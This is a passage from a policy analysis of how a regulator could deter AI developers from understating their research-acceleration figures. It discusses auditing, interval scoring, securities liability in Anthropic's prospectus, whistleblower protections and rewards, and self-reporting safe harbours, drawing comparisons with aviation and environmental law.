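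### Making a false report easier to prove

In the earlier example, an investigator had a 50% chance of noticing a false report and then a 40% chance of proving it, so the overall chance of proving a false report was 20%. If better checks raised both chances to 70%, the overall chance would be 49%, and the fine and other losses needed to deter a false report that saves $100 million would fall from $500 million to about $204 million.

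Prescribing how developers calculate a reported figure is the most effective way to settle disputes over what it means. The rule would name the tests, dates, comparison period and internal models that count, and give a formula for combining the results. The regulator could then show that a figure was false by repeating the calculation. Because the prescribed method may prove poor, the developer should also file its own best estimate and explain any difference between the two figures.

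The developer then has to preserve the inputs, including test results, computing logs, drafts of the report and any estimate of research speed that staff prepared for the board or investors. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice because employees destroyed documents. A reporting law could let the regulator presume that missing records would have supported the higher figure. Much of this material may exist anyway. Zinner reports that Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity once it crosses its threshold.

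Random audits raise the chance that the regulator checks a false report. If it re-examines one in five filings at random, a developer that under-reports capability gains for four quarters has a 59% chance of being audited at least once. Tips from employees can direct further audits, but the random ones should continue so that an audit doesn't reveal that an employee has come forward.

Requiring a named officer to sign a report puts some of the risk of penalties on that person. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company certify its quarterly and annual reports. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report risks a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the certification was willful. For an acceleration figure, the head of research should sign too. That person will probably want written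 assurances from team leaders first, which later become evidence of who knew what.

The signatory also has to be someone the authorities can bring to court. When Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty, US prosecutors charged six of its executives and employees but believed that five of them were in Germany. Having to sign can also make people so cautious that they write vaguer reports. Requiring specific numbers limits this.

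A duty to correct would require the developer to amend a report within a set period, such as ten days, of learning that it was materially wrong. This makes proof easier, because a regulator that can't show what the developer believed on the filing date may still be able to show what the developer learned a month later. Lower penalties for prompt corrections would make the duty easier to follow.

### Scoring the reported range

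A regulator that borrows the Basel method and collects forecasts can score the forecasts as well as count the exceptions. Each quarter, the developer would forecast its pace over the next six months as an 80% range, giving the result a 10% chance of landing above the range and a 10% chance of landing below it.

When the result arrives, the regulator takes the width of the range and, if the result falls outside it, adds ten times the distance to the nearest end. The total is called the interval score in statistics, and lower is better. A forecaster gets the lowest score on average by reporting the range it believes. The table shows three forecasts for a result that turns out to be 2x.

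| Range filed | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x to 2.5x | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1.2x to 1.6x | 0.4 | 10 × 0.4 = 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1x to 5x | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

A reported range scores badly if it is set too low or is so wide that it isn't useful. A regulator could charge a fee in proportion to how badly the range scores. This would not deter slight understatement, because moving a range down by 0.05 seldom makes it miss the actual result.

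A run of bad forecasts is stronger evidence of under-reporting than a single one. If the misses are independent, an honest developer has about a 4% chance of seeing three or more of eight results land above its forecast ranges. The chance is about 86% for a developer that sets its ranges so low that half its results land above them. Eight quarterly forecasts take two years, so the rule should use several tests each quarter, though a single breakthrough could raise all the results together.

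The Basel rules offer a sensible response to repeated misses. Once a bank has enough exceptions to enter the yellow zone, it has to show that its model is sound, and the supervisor doesn't have to prove that it is faulty. A developer with three high results in eight could likewise be required to justify its method or accept an outside estimate.

### Anthropic's threshold in its share prospectus

American securities law already requires signatures and corrections, and can impose liability without proof of intent. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, brought the company's statements about its research speed under these rules. Zinner compared three versions of the passage on research speed.

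In the original version, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that it had previously failed to identify one in time, and that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold in its safety policy. On November 10, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" and removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

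Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. But Anthropic didn't tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

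METR published its two reports on November 5, between the second and third versions, and they may have influenced the change. Securities law also gave Anthropic a reason to update the wording. A warning that something may happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent, partly on this ground, over a privacy bug the company had already found.

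Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable if its registration statement contains a material misstatement when it takes effect. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors, the officers who sign and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they show they took reasonable care. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for the document's accuracy, so the law relies heavily on the threat of lawsuits to deter misstatements.

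That threat is large compared with the fines in AI law. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17 before the registration took effect, proposes selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion. If a misstatement cost investors $2.50 a share, damages could reach about $2 billion. That equals the fine and other losses needed to deter a company from a false report that would save it $100 million and have a 5% chance of being proved false.

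However, investors can recover only their own losses, and they may not lose anything when a company understates how fast its research is accelerating. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. If investors learned that research was moving faster than the company had told them, the share price might rise. They would lose money if the news led the government to block a release, but the public could face a serious danger even if the share price never fell.

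Liability also depends on whether a fact is material, meaning that it would matter to a reasonable investor. The difference between 1.8x and 2.2x could decide whether a developer needs an outside audit, yet matter little to someone buying shares. At a company as large as Alphabet, even a big change in Google DeepMind's research speed might not be material. A developer that sells no securities to the public files no prospectus. The federal ban on securities fraud still covers its private share sales, but investors suing under that ban must prove intent or recklessness.

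The law also gives estimates some protection. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Once a company has gone public, the law protects many forecasts that come with proper warnings. The court ruled in *Macquarie* (2024) that investors can't use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over pure silence. A public company could therefore leave research acceleration out of its later reports, unless another rule required disclosure or the omission made another statement misleading.

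Anthropic's disclosure is also weak evidence that liability can overcome a strong incentive to understate, because meeting the threshold commits the company mainly to security research, alignment assessments and further reports, all of which it chose itself. No one has yet observed what a developer reports in a prospectus when a high figure would delay its next model by a month.

A reporting law could impose liability without proof of intent, as Section 11 does, but drop the limits that come from protecting investors. It would cover private developers and require a figure every quarter. The regulator could penalize a false figure without showing that anyone had lost money, and a misstatement would count as material if the correct figure would have changed the developer's duties.

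## Protecting and paying insiders who report understatement

A regulator that doesn't have to prove intent still has to find out that a figure is false. The employees who ran the tests or wrote the earlier drafts are the most likely to know. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Among the cases that someone other than management brought to light, employees exposed about 17%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%.

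An insider can make an understatement easier to notice and to prove. Suppose 20 employees know that a developer's best estimate is higher than the figure it filed, and each has a 3% chance of telling the regulator. If they decide independently, there is a 46% chance that at least one does. In the earlier example, an investigator had a 50% chance of noticing anyway, so the chance that the understatement is noticed rises to 73%. If the employee can also point to a planning memo with the higher figure, the chance of proof might rise from 40% to 70%, which would raise the overall chance that the understatement is noticed and proved from 20% to 51%.

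Colleagues don't really decide independently, since whatever frightens one probably frightens the rest. A developer that intends to understate the figure can also show it to fewer people. If only five people know it, the chance that at least one reports the understatement drops to 14%.

### Why people who know stay silent

Insiders' fear of losing their jobs is realistic. In 82% of the cases where Dyck and colleagues could identify the employee, that person reported losing the job, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. Foreign staff risk more, because someone on an American H-1B work visa generally has 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor or leave the country.

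Confidentiality agreements add a legal threat. In 2024 OpenAI dropped terms under which departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. That year Senator Chuck Grassley also wrote to the company about allegedly illegal nondisclosure agreements, according to his office.

Much of an AI researcher's pay is in shares, which could lose value if a report led to a fine or a delayed release. Dismissal costs the researcher far more. Suppose a company fires a researcher who has a $500,000 salary and $4 million in unvested shares, which it hands over only if the researcher stays. If the researcher wins in court after a year out of work, double back pay would come to $1 million. If the researcher doesn't return to the job and the court ignores the shares, that still leaves a loss of $3.5 million before any other damages.

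People probably also stay silent because they are unsure about the law. A researcher who sees a low figure in a report may not know whether it broke any rule, and most of the protections below depend on whether it did.

### Protection from retaliation

AI bills now copy the whistleblower protections in an aviation law, the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century (AIR21), which Congress passed in 2000. AIR21 lets airline workers who report safety violations complain to the Labor Department if their employer punishes them. Congress extended this protection to workers at aircraft manufacturers after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The worker has to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

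This favors the worker on paper, but in practice most complaints end in dismissal, withdrawal or a settlement, and official findings for the worker are rare. Even a good case can take years. Karlene Petitt, a Delta Air Lines pilot, gave managers a safety report in January 2016, and the airline sent her for a psychiatric examination. A Labor Department judge ruled for her in December 2020. These outcomes don't show how many employers the law deterred from retaliating, which is what a drafter would most like to know.

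Many whistleblower cases under other statutes have failed because the law defined covered employees narrowly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report shareholder fraud. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress had to amend the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court later extended it to contractors' employees.

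Who receives the report matters just as much. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 strengthened protection for whistleblowers, but in 2018 the Supreme Court limited it to people who report to the SEC. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) suggests the ruling partly caused that year's record number of tips. If so, a law that protects only reports to the government encourages employees to bypass their managers.

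### Secure channels

A secure channel helps people who would rather not rely on a lawsuit afterwards. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, update the reporter monthly, and share reports each quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. Employees can also use the state attorney general's hotline. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law for its secure channel and for making companies post notices of employees' rights. The European AI Office opened an encrypted tool for anonymous reports in November 2025.

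The evidence on reporting channels is thinner than on rewards. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that companies with more internal reports went on to have fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. But well-run companies may attract more reports, so the channel may not be the cause. Anonymity also offers less protection in a small group. If eight people attended the meeting about the acceleration figure, the company has only eight people to suspect when someone anonymously reports what happened there.

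### Rewards

The SEC pays people whose original information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. They share 10% to 30% of the sanctions in each case, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The SEC's 2026 total comes from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), and the earlier totals come from the law firm Phillips & Cohen.

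| Fiscal year | People paid | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, up from 24,980 the year before. Few tipsters receive awards, and the amounts are so uneven that averages are misleading. The agency denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Later that fiscal year, when awards totaled $88 million, Whistleblower Network News calculated that three people had received nearly 90% of the money.

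Rewards seem to help expose fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. In health care, an employee can often sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and keep a share of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues saw no sign that these rewards led to more frivolous suits. Some of the gap between industries may have other causes, though, since many clerks and nurses can see what a hospital bills.

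*Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compares two groups of companies. One group already faced paid whistleblowers under state laws because state pension funds owned their shares. The other first faced them under the SEC program, and accounting fraud became less likely in that group relative to the first. Dodd-Frank introduced the reward, the new protection and the SEC's whistleblower office together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward. Most fraud also stays hidden, so a study of this kind has to estimate it.

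A reward set as a percentage of the fine will motivate insiders only if the fine is large enough. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum fine is $300,000, which wouldn't tempt the researcher who stands to lose $3.5 million. Ten percent of a $500 million fine is $50 million, which makes a tip worth $10 million on average even if only one in five leads to payment. Where fines are low, the law would need a fixed minimum reward, which a levy on developers could fund.

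Daily fines can give employees a reason to delay reporting. If the fine grows by $1 million a day, a reward set at 20% of the fine grows by $200,000 a day. The SEC can cut an award for unreasonable delay, and an AI reward program should do the same. The program should also pay for records that contradict the filed figure rather than for rival estimates, because paying for estimates would attract researchers with high guesses.

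### A report of 1.8x and a belief in 2.3x

Suppose a developer reports an acceleration of 1.8x, but one of its researchers believes the true figure is 2.3x. The researcher might have reached that figure by analyzing test scores, or might have seen a memo in which management used 2.3x to plan chip orders. Only the memo would be direct evidence of understatement. Honest estimates can differ by more than 0.5x, as METR's did for Anthropic, so a researcher who has only their own analysis could reasonably disagree with an honest report.

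Two of the protections below are not law. A bipartisan group of senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on May 15, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The bill has the backing of 22 groups, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but the bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no further action as of June 5, 2026. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would also protect whistleblowers. That act is a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan wrote before they introduced the FRONTIER Act.

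| Law | Does it protect this disclosure? | Who may receive it | What the researcher must reasonably believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Only for staff responsible for critical-incident risk, and only if the figure misstates catastrophic risk or compliance with the developer's framework | State attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, covered colleagues who can investigate | The developer broke SB 53's transparency rules, or its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
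| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 (in force) | For any employee, if the false figure broke a law | Government agencies, supervisors, colleagues who can investigate | The developer broke a state or federal law or regulation |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Perhaps; more likely if the figure went to a federal agency or investors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, colleagues who can act | The developer broke federal law, or failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
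| Section 113 (draft) | Probably only if the figure broke federal law | Same as the bill | The developer broke a federal law related to AI |
| EU whistleblower directive (covers AI Act breaches since August 2026) | Yes, if the figure was part of a breach of the AI Act | Company channel, national authorities, AI Office; the public in limited cases | The information is true and concerns a breach |

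California's law has the narrowest definition of who can report. AGORA's copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A researcher who trains models and knows how fast they improve may well fall outside this definition. Section 1102.5 covers that researcher but requires a breach of law, and a false acceleration figure isn't clearly one. The argument that it is a breach is strongest when the developer's own framework has a threshold at 2x. A false report of 1.8x then implies that the developer hasn't crossed the threshold, so it could amount to a false statement about complying with the framework, which SB 53 forbids.

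The Senate bill also covers contractors and former employees. But no federal law requires companies to report an acceleration figure, so filing a low one only in California probably breaks no federal rule. The researcher would have to rely on the bill's other ground, a failure "to appropriately respond" to a danger. Gitau and colleagues want to delete those words because the employee would have to show both that the danger exists and that the company's response was inadequate. An employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. In the test case, the researcher would also have to explain why research at 2.3x is a specific danger when research at 1.8x is not.

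Section 113 drops the danger ground from its definition of a violation. A cross-reference to the statute that protects federal employees may restore it, since that statute covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. But the statute wasn't written for private companies, and an employer would dispute that reading. The draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. Section 1102.5 would survive as a general employment law, but there might be no state AI rule left for a developer to break.

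Both federal texts use AIR21's procedure and appear to adopt its 90-day deadline for filing a complaint with the Labor Department. They give workers six years to sue in federal court, but only after filing that complaint. A drafter who wants the longer period should state it for both the complaint and the lawsuit.

The EU directive comes closest to covering this case. Besides reports of plain violations, it protects reports of acts that defeat a rule's purpose, which could include giving a literally true but misleading figure. If the developer gave 1.8x in response to a Commission request for information, the researcher with the memo would have a good claim to protection, but if the figure appeared only in a blog post, there may be no breach to report. A researcher in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool but probably can't rely on European law to get a job back from an American employer.

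### Wording for a reporting law

The simplest way to remove the doubt is to protect disclosures about the filed figure itself. A law that requires an acceleration report could add this:

> A developer must not retaliate against a covered person for disclosing information that the person reasonably believes shows that a reported figure, range or method departs from the developer's own best estimate at the time of filing, or omits something the report needs to avoid being misleading. The covered person need not show that the figure was wrong, that anyone meant to deceive, that the error created a danger, or that the developer broke another law. "Covered person" means a current or former employee or contractor, and anyone the developer gave access, under a written agreement, to non-public systems or information. A covered person may disclose to the agency that receives the report, an attorney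 general, a member or committee of the legislature, the independent measurer, or anyone at the developer with authority to correct the report. No agreement may restrict such a disclosure. Retaliation includes cancelling or withholding shares, vested or not, blocking their sale, withdrawing an evaluator's access, and threatening a person's immigration status.

Paragraph 3 adapts a proposal by Gitau and colleagues. They point out that an outside evaluator's staff may see a developer report test results selectively, but that under the Senate bill those staff are not the developer's employees or contractors. METR's team at Anthropic was in roughly that position.

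Gitau and colleagues also propose presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a disclosure is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise, and fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $200 million per violation. Under the Senate bill as written, a company that retaliates pays only what it owes the employee. The early court orders that Gitau and colleagues propose matter more for someone with a 60-day visa deadline, and SB 53 already lets a judge issue them on reasonable cause to believe that retaliation has occurred.

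Paragraph 1 still may not help a researcher whose only evidence is a private calculation. That researcher needs a way to disagree without accusing anyone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its staff file a formal "differing professional opinion". An AI law could similarly require developers to keep signed dissenting estimates with each filing, where the regulator can read them. The researcher would record 2.3x and the reasons for it. If several colleagues did the same, the regulator would have grounds to check the 1.8x in the filing.

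### Trade secrets, mistakes and internal candor

Companies will object that whistleblowers leak trade secrets. Federal law already gives people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This again leaves a gap for understatements that don't appear to break the law. Paragraph 5 would close that gap for agreements but not for trade-secret suits, so the law should extend the immunity to disclosures about a filed figure. An insider can usually show an understatement by giving the regulator a number, a date and the location of a document, without revealing the training method.

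The risk is greater once a report leaves the office that first received it. California exempts employees' reports from its public-records law, but officials may, after strongly considering the risk to trade secrets, share them with the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies and the federal government. Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when a danger is imminent and serious. A drafter could allow public disclosure in these cases but limit what the employee may publish to the two figures and the fact that they differ.

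Some reports will be mistaken, and a reasonable-belief standard is meant to protect the employees who make them. Courts usually ask whether the employee sincerely held the belief and whether someone with the same training and information could have held it. Knowingly false reports get no protection. Mistaken reports still take up investigators' time. The SEC received 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025 and filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 (SEC, 2026), not all of which began with a tip. A regulator of five or six developers would receive far fewer reports, and could start by asking each reporter which record contradicts the filing.

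The harm to internal candor is harder to answer. If any colleague might collect millions by forwarding a memo, managers may stop writing down high estimates, or discuss them only in a small group. The regulator would then lose the drafts it needs to prove an understatement, and a record-keeping duty would preserve only what people write down.

One partial remedy is to make internal reporting at least as safe and as profitable as reporting to the regulator. Under SEC rules, an employee who reports internally and then goes to the agency within 120 days is credited with the date of the internal report, so a colleague can't claim the reward by reaching the agency first. For a quarterly acceleration figure, 120 days is too long. Ten days would match the correction period suggested earlier and give the developer a chance to fix the report. An employee who fears retaliation or the destruction of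 records should still be free to go straight to the regulator.

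## Safe harbours for candid reports and corrections

A developer that discovers its filed figure was too low, perhaps because an employee has complained, will correct it only if it expects to be better off than if it keeps quiet. A safe harbour makes correction more attractive by waiving or reducing penalties for those who disclose in a prescribed way. If it waives too much, developers can under-report and then correct the figure just before someone catches them.

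### Fines for those who report themselves

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 how a regulator can charge self-reporters less without weakening deterrence. Suppose inspectors enforce a pollution rule by visiting one factory in five at random and fining each violator they find $1 million, so a violator can expect to pay $200,000. If the regulator offers a fine of $199,000 to any factory that reports itself, every violator does slightly better by reporting, but breaking the rule still costs almost as much as before.

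Inspectors then need to visit only a fifth of the 900 factories that didn't report, or 180 instead of 200. The regulator also learns of all 100 violations rather than about 20, so the cleanup can start sooner. Factory owners who dislike risk also benefit, because they swap a one-in-five chance of losing $1 million for a smaller, certain bill.

This works only if inspectors keep visiting factories that don't report. If they visited only one in ten, not reporting would cost a violator $100,000 on average, and no violator would pay $199,000 to report. The reduced fine also can't be much lower than $200,000, because at $20,000 every violator would still report, but breaking the rule would cost only a tenth as much.

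Kaplow and Shavell assumed that offenders already know what they have done. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, studied companies that have to investigate to find out, and may not want to because they fear that regulators will use the results against them. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose making the fine depend on how hard the company investigated. AI developers are in a similar position, since estimating research acceleration takes work and produces memos that regulators could use against them. A developer that never makes an estimate has nothing to correct, so a reporting law needs a duty to measure as well as a duty to report.

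From 1993, many American states passed laws that waived penalties for companies that reported their own environmental violations (immunity) or kept companies' internal audits out of court (privilege). *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003. It found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it. That fits the theory, though states with generous laws may also have differed in ways the study couldn't control for.

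### Pilots who report to NASA

The Aviation Safety Reporting System dates from 1975. According to the pilots' association AOPA, it followed the investigation of a 1974 airline crash, which revealed that people in the aviation system weren't sharing information. Anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, can report a mistake or a hazard. The reports go to NASA, which can't punish the people who file them, rather than to the FAA, which can.

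FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how NASA handles a report.

1. The reporter fills in a form with a detachable strip for a name and contact details.
2. NASA staff screen the report. They forward accounts of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.
3. For every other report, they stamp the strip with the time and return it to the reporter without keeping a copy.
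4. They delete anything else that could identify the people involved, analyse the report and share what they learn.

The FAA promises not to seek reports filed with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System or use them in enforcement, except for those about crimes and accidents. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

The returned strip also protects the pilot. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still make a formal finding against the pilot, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if certain conditions are met. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must have had no FAA finding of violation in the previous five years, and must have sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation or of when they knew or should have known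 about it. According to AOPA, pilots often file to get this waiver. Since they lose almost nothing by filing, they have a reason to report even mistakes that nobody else noticed.

Two features of the system don't carry over to AI. NASA can conceal a pilot's identity by removing the name from a report because there are so many pilots, but the same step wouldn't conceal which of five frontier developers had filed one. The waiver also excludes deliberate violations, which makes sense for pilots because most of them don't intend to fly at the wrong altitude. In an AI reporting law, the same exclusion would deny protection to developers that deliberately reported a low figure and later want to correct it, and those are the corrections a regulator most wants.

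### Southwest Airlines' missed inspections

Airlines can report their own violations directly to the FAA through the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. An airline that does so avoids a penalty if it also develops a comprehensive solution to the problem.

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed mandatory checks for fuselage cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. The FAA had ordered such checks after an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large part of its hull in flight in 1988. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) reports that Southwest told the FAA inspector who oversaw its maintenance a day after the discovery. Airlines must ground aircraft in this situation, but the inspector did not insist on it and instead encouraged Southwest to file a formal disclosure that would spare it any penalty. The FAA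 accepted the disclosure on March 19.

When Southwest filed its report, it stated that it was back in compliance, meaning it had inspected or grounded every affected aircraft. But it kept flying them, making 1,451 flights with about 145,000 passengers in the eight days after it first told the FAA. When it inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five. According to AIN (2008), Boeing maintained that flying them for up to 10 days before inspection did not endanger anyone. Even if Boeing was right, Southwest was using a program for reporting violations as cover while it continued to violate the rules.

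The same weakness had appeared before. Southwest violated four safety directives eight times between December 2006 and early 2008, and the FAA repeatedly accepted the airline's disclosures without checking that it had fixed the cause. One inspector could both accept and close a disclosure without a manager's review. The manager of Southwest's side of the program had recently worked for that inspector at the FAA, and had moved to the airline in two weeks.

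The case came out because two other FAA inspectors reported it. The agency took one of them off oversight work for five months after an anonymous complaint that nobody substantiated. The FAA later proposed to fine Southwest more than $10 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General recommended that a second official review each disclosure, and that inspectors check whether the last fix worked before accepting another report of the same violation. The FAA agreed to both, but refused to rotate its supervising inspectors between airlines.

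An AI developer could correct its figure from 1.9x to 2.3x on a Monday and still release a model under the rules for 1.9x that Friday. The duties for the higher figure should therefore apply from the day the developer files the correction.

### The EPA's Audit Policy

The EPA's Audit Policy, adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000, has the best-studied record of any of these schemes. The agency divides a civil penalty into two parts. The first recovers the economic benefit of the violation, such as the money a plant saved by not buying a filter. The second, called the gravity component, punishes the violation according to its severity. A company that reports its own violation and meets nine conditions pays no gravity component, but the EPA can still collect the economic benefit.

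- The company found the violation through regular audits or a compliance system, and the law didn't already require the monitoring that revealed it.
- It told the agency in writing within 21 days, before a regulator or anyone else was likely to expose the violation.
- It corrected the violation, usually within 60 days, took steps to prevent another and cooperated with the agency.
- The violation was not a repeat, caused no serious harm or imminent danger, and did not breach a court order or settlement.

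A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery still gets 75% off the gravity component. The disclosure deadline was originally 10 days. According to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*, 53 of the first 274 disclosures missed it, and about half of those met all the other conditions.

Companies have mostly used the policy to disclose failures to report or keep records. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 violations disclosed under the policy from 1994 to 1999 with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. Reporting and record-keeping failures made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations and 17.0% of those the agency found. The average fine per disclosed violation, before any discount, was $5,674, compared with $17,800 in ordinary administrative cases and $527,236 in cases that went to court. In one much-publicized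 case, the telephone company GTE disclosed more than 500 failures to tell local authorities about batteries containing acid.

The way the discount works may explain this. A company that reports pays only the economic benefit, while one that stays silent risks paying the gravity component too. GTE's economic benefit was $52,264 and its gravity component $2.38 million, so reporting was cheaper if it saw more than about a 2% chance of getting caught. For a plant that saved $600,000 by not installing pollution controls and faces a gravity component of $400,000, reporting is cheaper only if that chance exceeds 60%. Doubling both parts of the fine would not change these thresholds, because they depend only on the ratio between the two parts.

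Pfaff and Sanchirico had too little data to test this explanation against others. Paperwork violations may be cheaper to find. Companies may also fear lawsuits, since neighbors can more easily sue over an illegal discharge than over a missing form that the company has since filed. Some companies may have reported small violations to distract the agency from large ones.

Another study, *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, compared 551 companies that used the policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that were caught breaking environmental law. It also found that companies mostly disclosed reporting violations. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement made companies more likely to come forward, which fits poorly with Kaplow and Shavell's argument. The discount may have been too small to draw out disclosures of serious violations at any realistic rate of inspection.

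Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied whether plants covered by the Clean Air Act behaved better after reporting their own violations. Among plants with clean records, those that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to have fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. Self-reporting plants with a history of violations showed no such improvement, and regulators did not significantly relax their scrutiny of them. The published version (Toffel and Short 2011) concludes that the lighter treatment was justified.

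Companies that voluntarily disclose violations may already have been planning to improve, so the policy didn't necessarily cause the change. But an inspector deciding where to go next needs only a reliable sign of which plants will comply, and a disclosure from a plant with a good record seems to be one. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* reports that Short also found regulators get more out of companies' promises to police themselves by watching the companies than by warning them.

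### Forecasts with warnings attached

American securities law has a safe harbour for statements that may turn out to be wrong, which are closer to a developer's estimates of its own research speed. Congress created it in 1995 because companies might stop making forecasts if they feared lawsuits over the ones that failed. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*, investors can't win a private suit over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as one and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the results differ. The company is also protected if the investors can't prove that whoever made or approved the statement actually knew it was false.

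Because either ground is enough, some courts have held that a company with good enough warnings is protected even if its executives knew the forecast was false. The protection applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring a case. It doesn't cover statements in connection with an initial public offering, such as those in Anthropic's share prospectus. It also creates no duty to update an outdated forecast.

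Critics object that boilerplate can satisfy the requirement for warnings. Lawyers advise companies to compile exhaustive lists of generic hazards, from natural disasters to geopolitical tension, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has suggested moving the common hazards into a shared list outside companies' annual reports and adding a safe harbour for companies that fail to mention how widely publicized events affect them. Companies may keep their long lists out of habit despite such reforms. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that most did so after the SEC tried to reduce disclosure requirements in 2020.

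If an AI safe harbour used the same wording, developers would soon put an identical paragraph in every filing, saying that measures of research speed are uncertain and that the true figure may differ materially. The regulator would learn nothing from it. The range and probabilities suggested earlier are harder to turn into boilerplate. A developer that wants protection for an uncertain estimate should also have to name the specific evidence that would change that estimate, such as the scores of a model still in training.

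### When a high figure breaks no rule

The pilot, the airline and the polluting plant had all broken a rule, so a regulator could offer to forgive them. A developer that truthfully reports 2.3x hasn't broken a rule and owes no fine, so waiving fines gives it no reason to report. It fears the cost of the duties that follow from an honest report, *C(t)*, along with lawsuits, bad publicity and the attention of other agencies.

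An upward correction differs because the earlier low figure may have been a violation. Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning applies here, with one complication. Suppose the developer in the earlier example was at 2.1x but filed 1.9x to avoid duties that would cost $100 million. If the regulator proves this, the developer must pay a $500 million fine and meet the duties it avoided, which costs it $600 million in total. If it corrects the figure itself, it bears the $100 million cost plus any fine the safe harbour leaves in place.

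| Chance of discovery and proof | Expected cost of silence | Largest remaining fine at which correcting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $60 million | None; silence is cheaper even with no fine |
| 20% | $120 million | $20 million |
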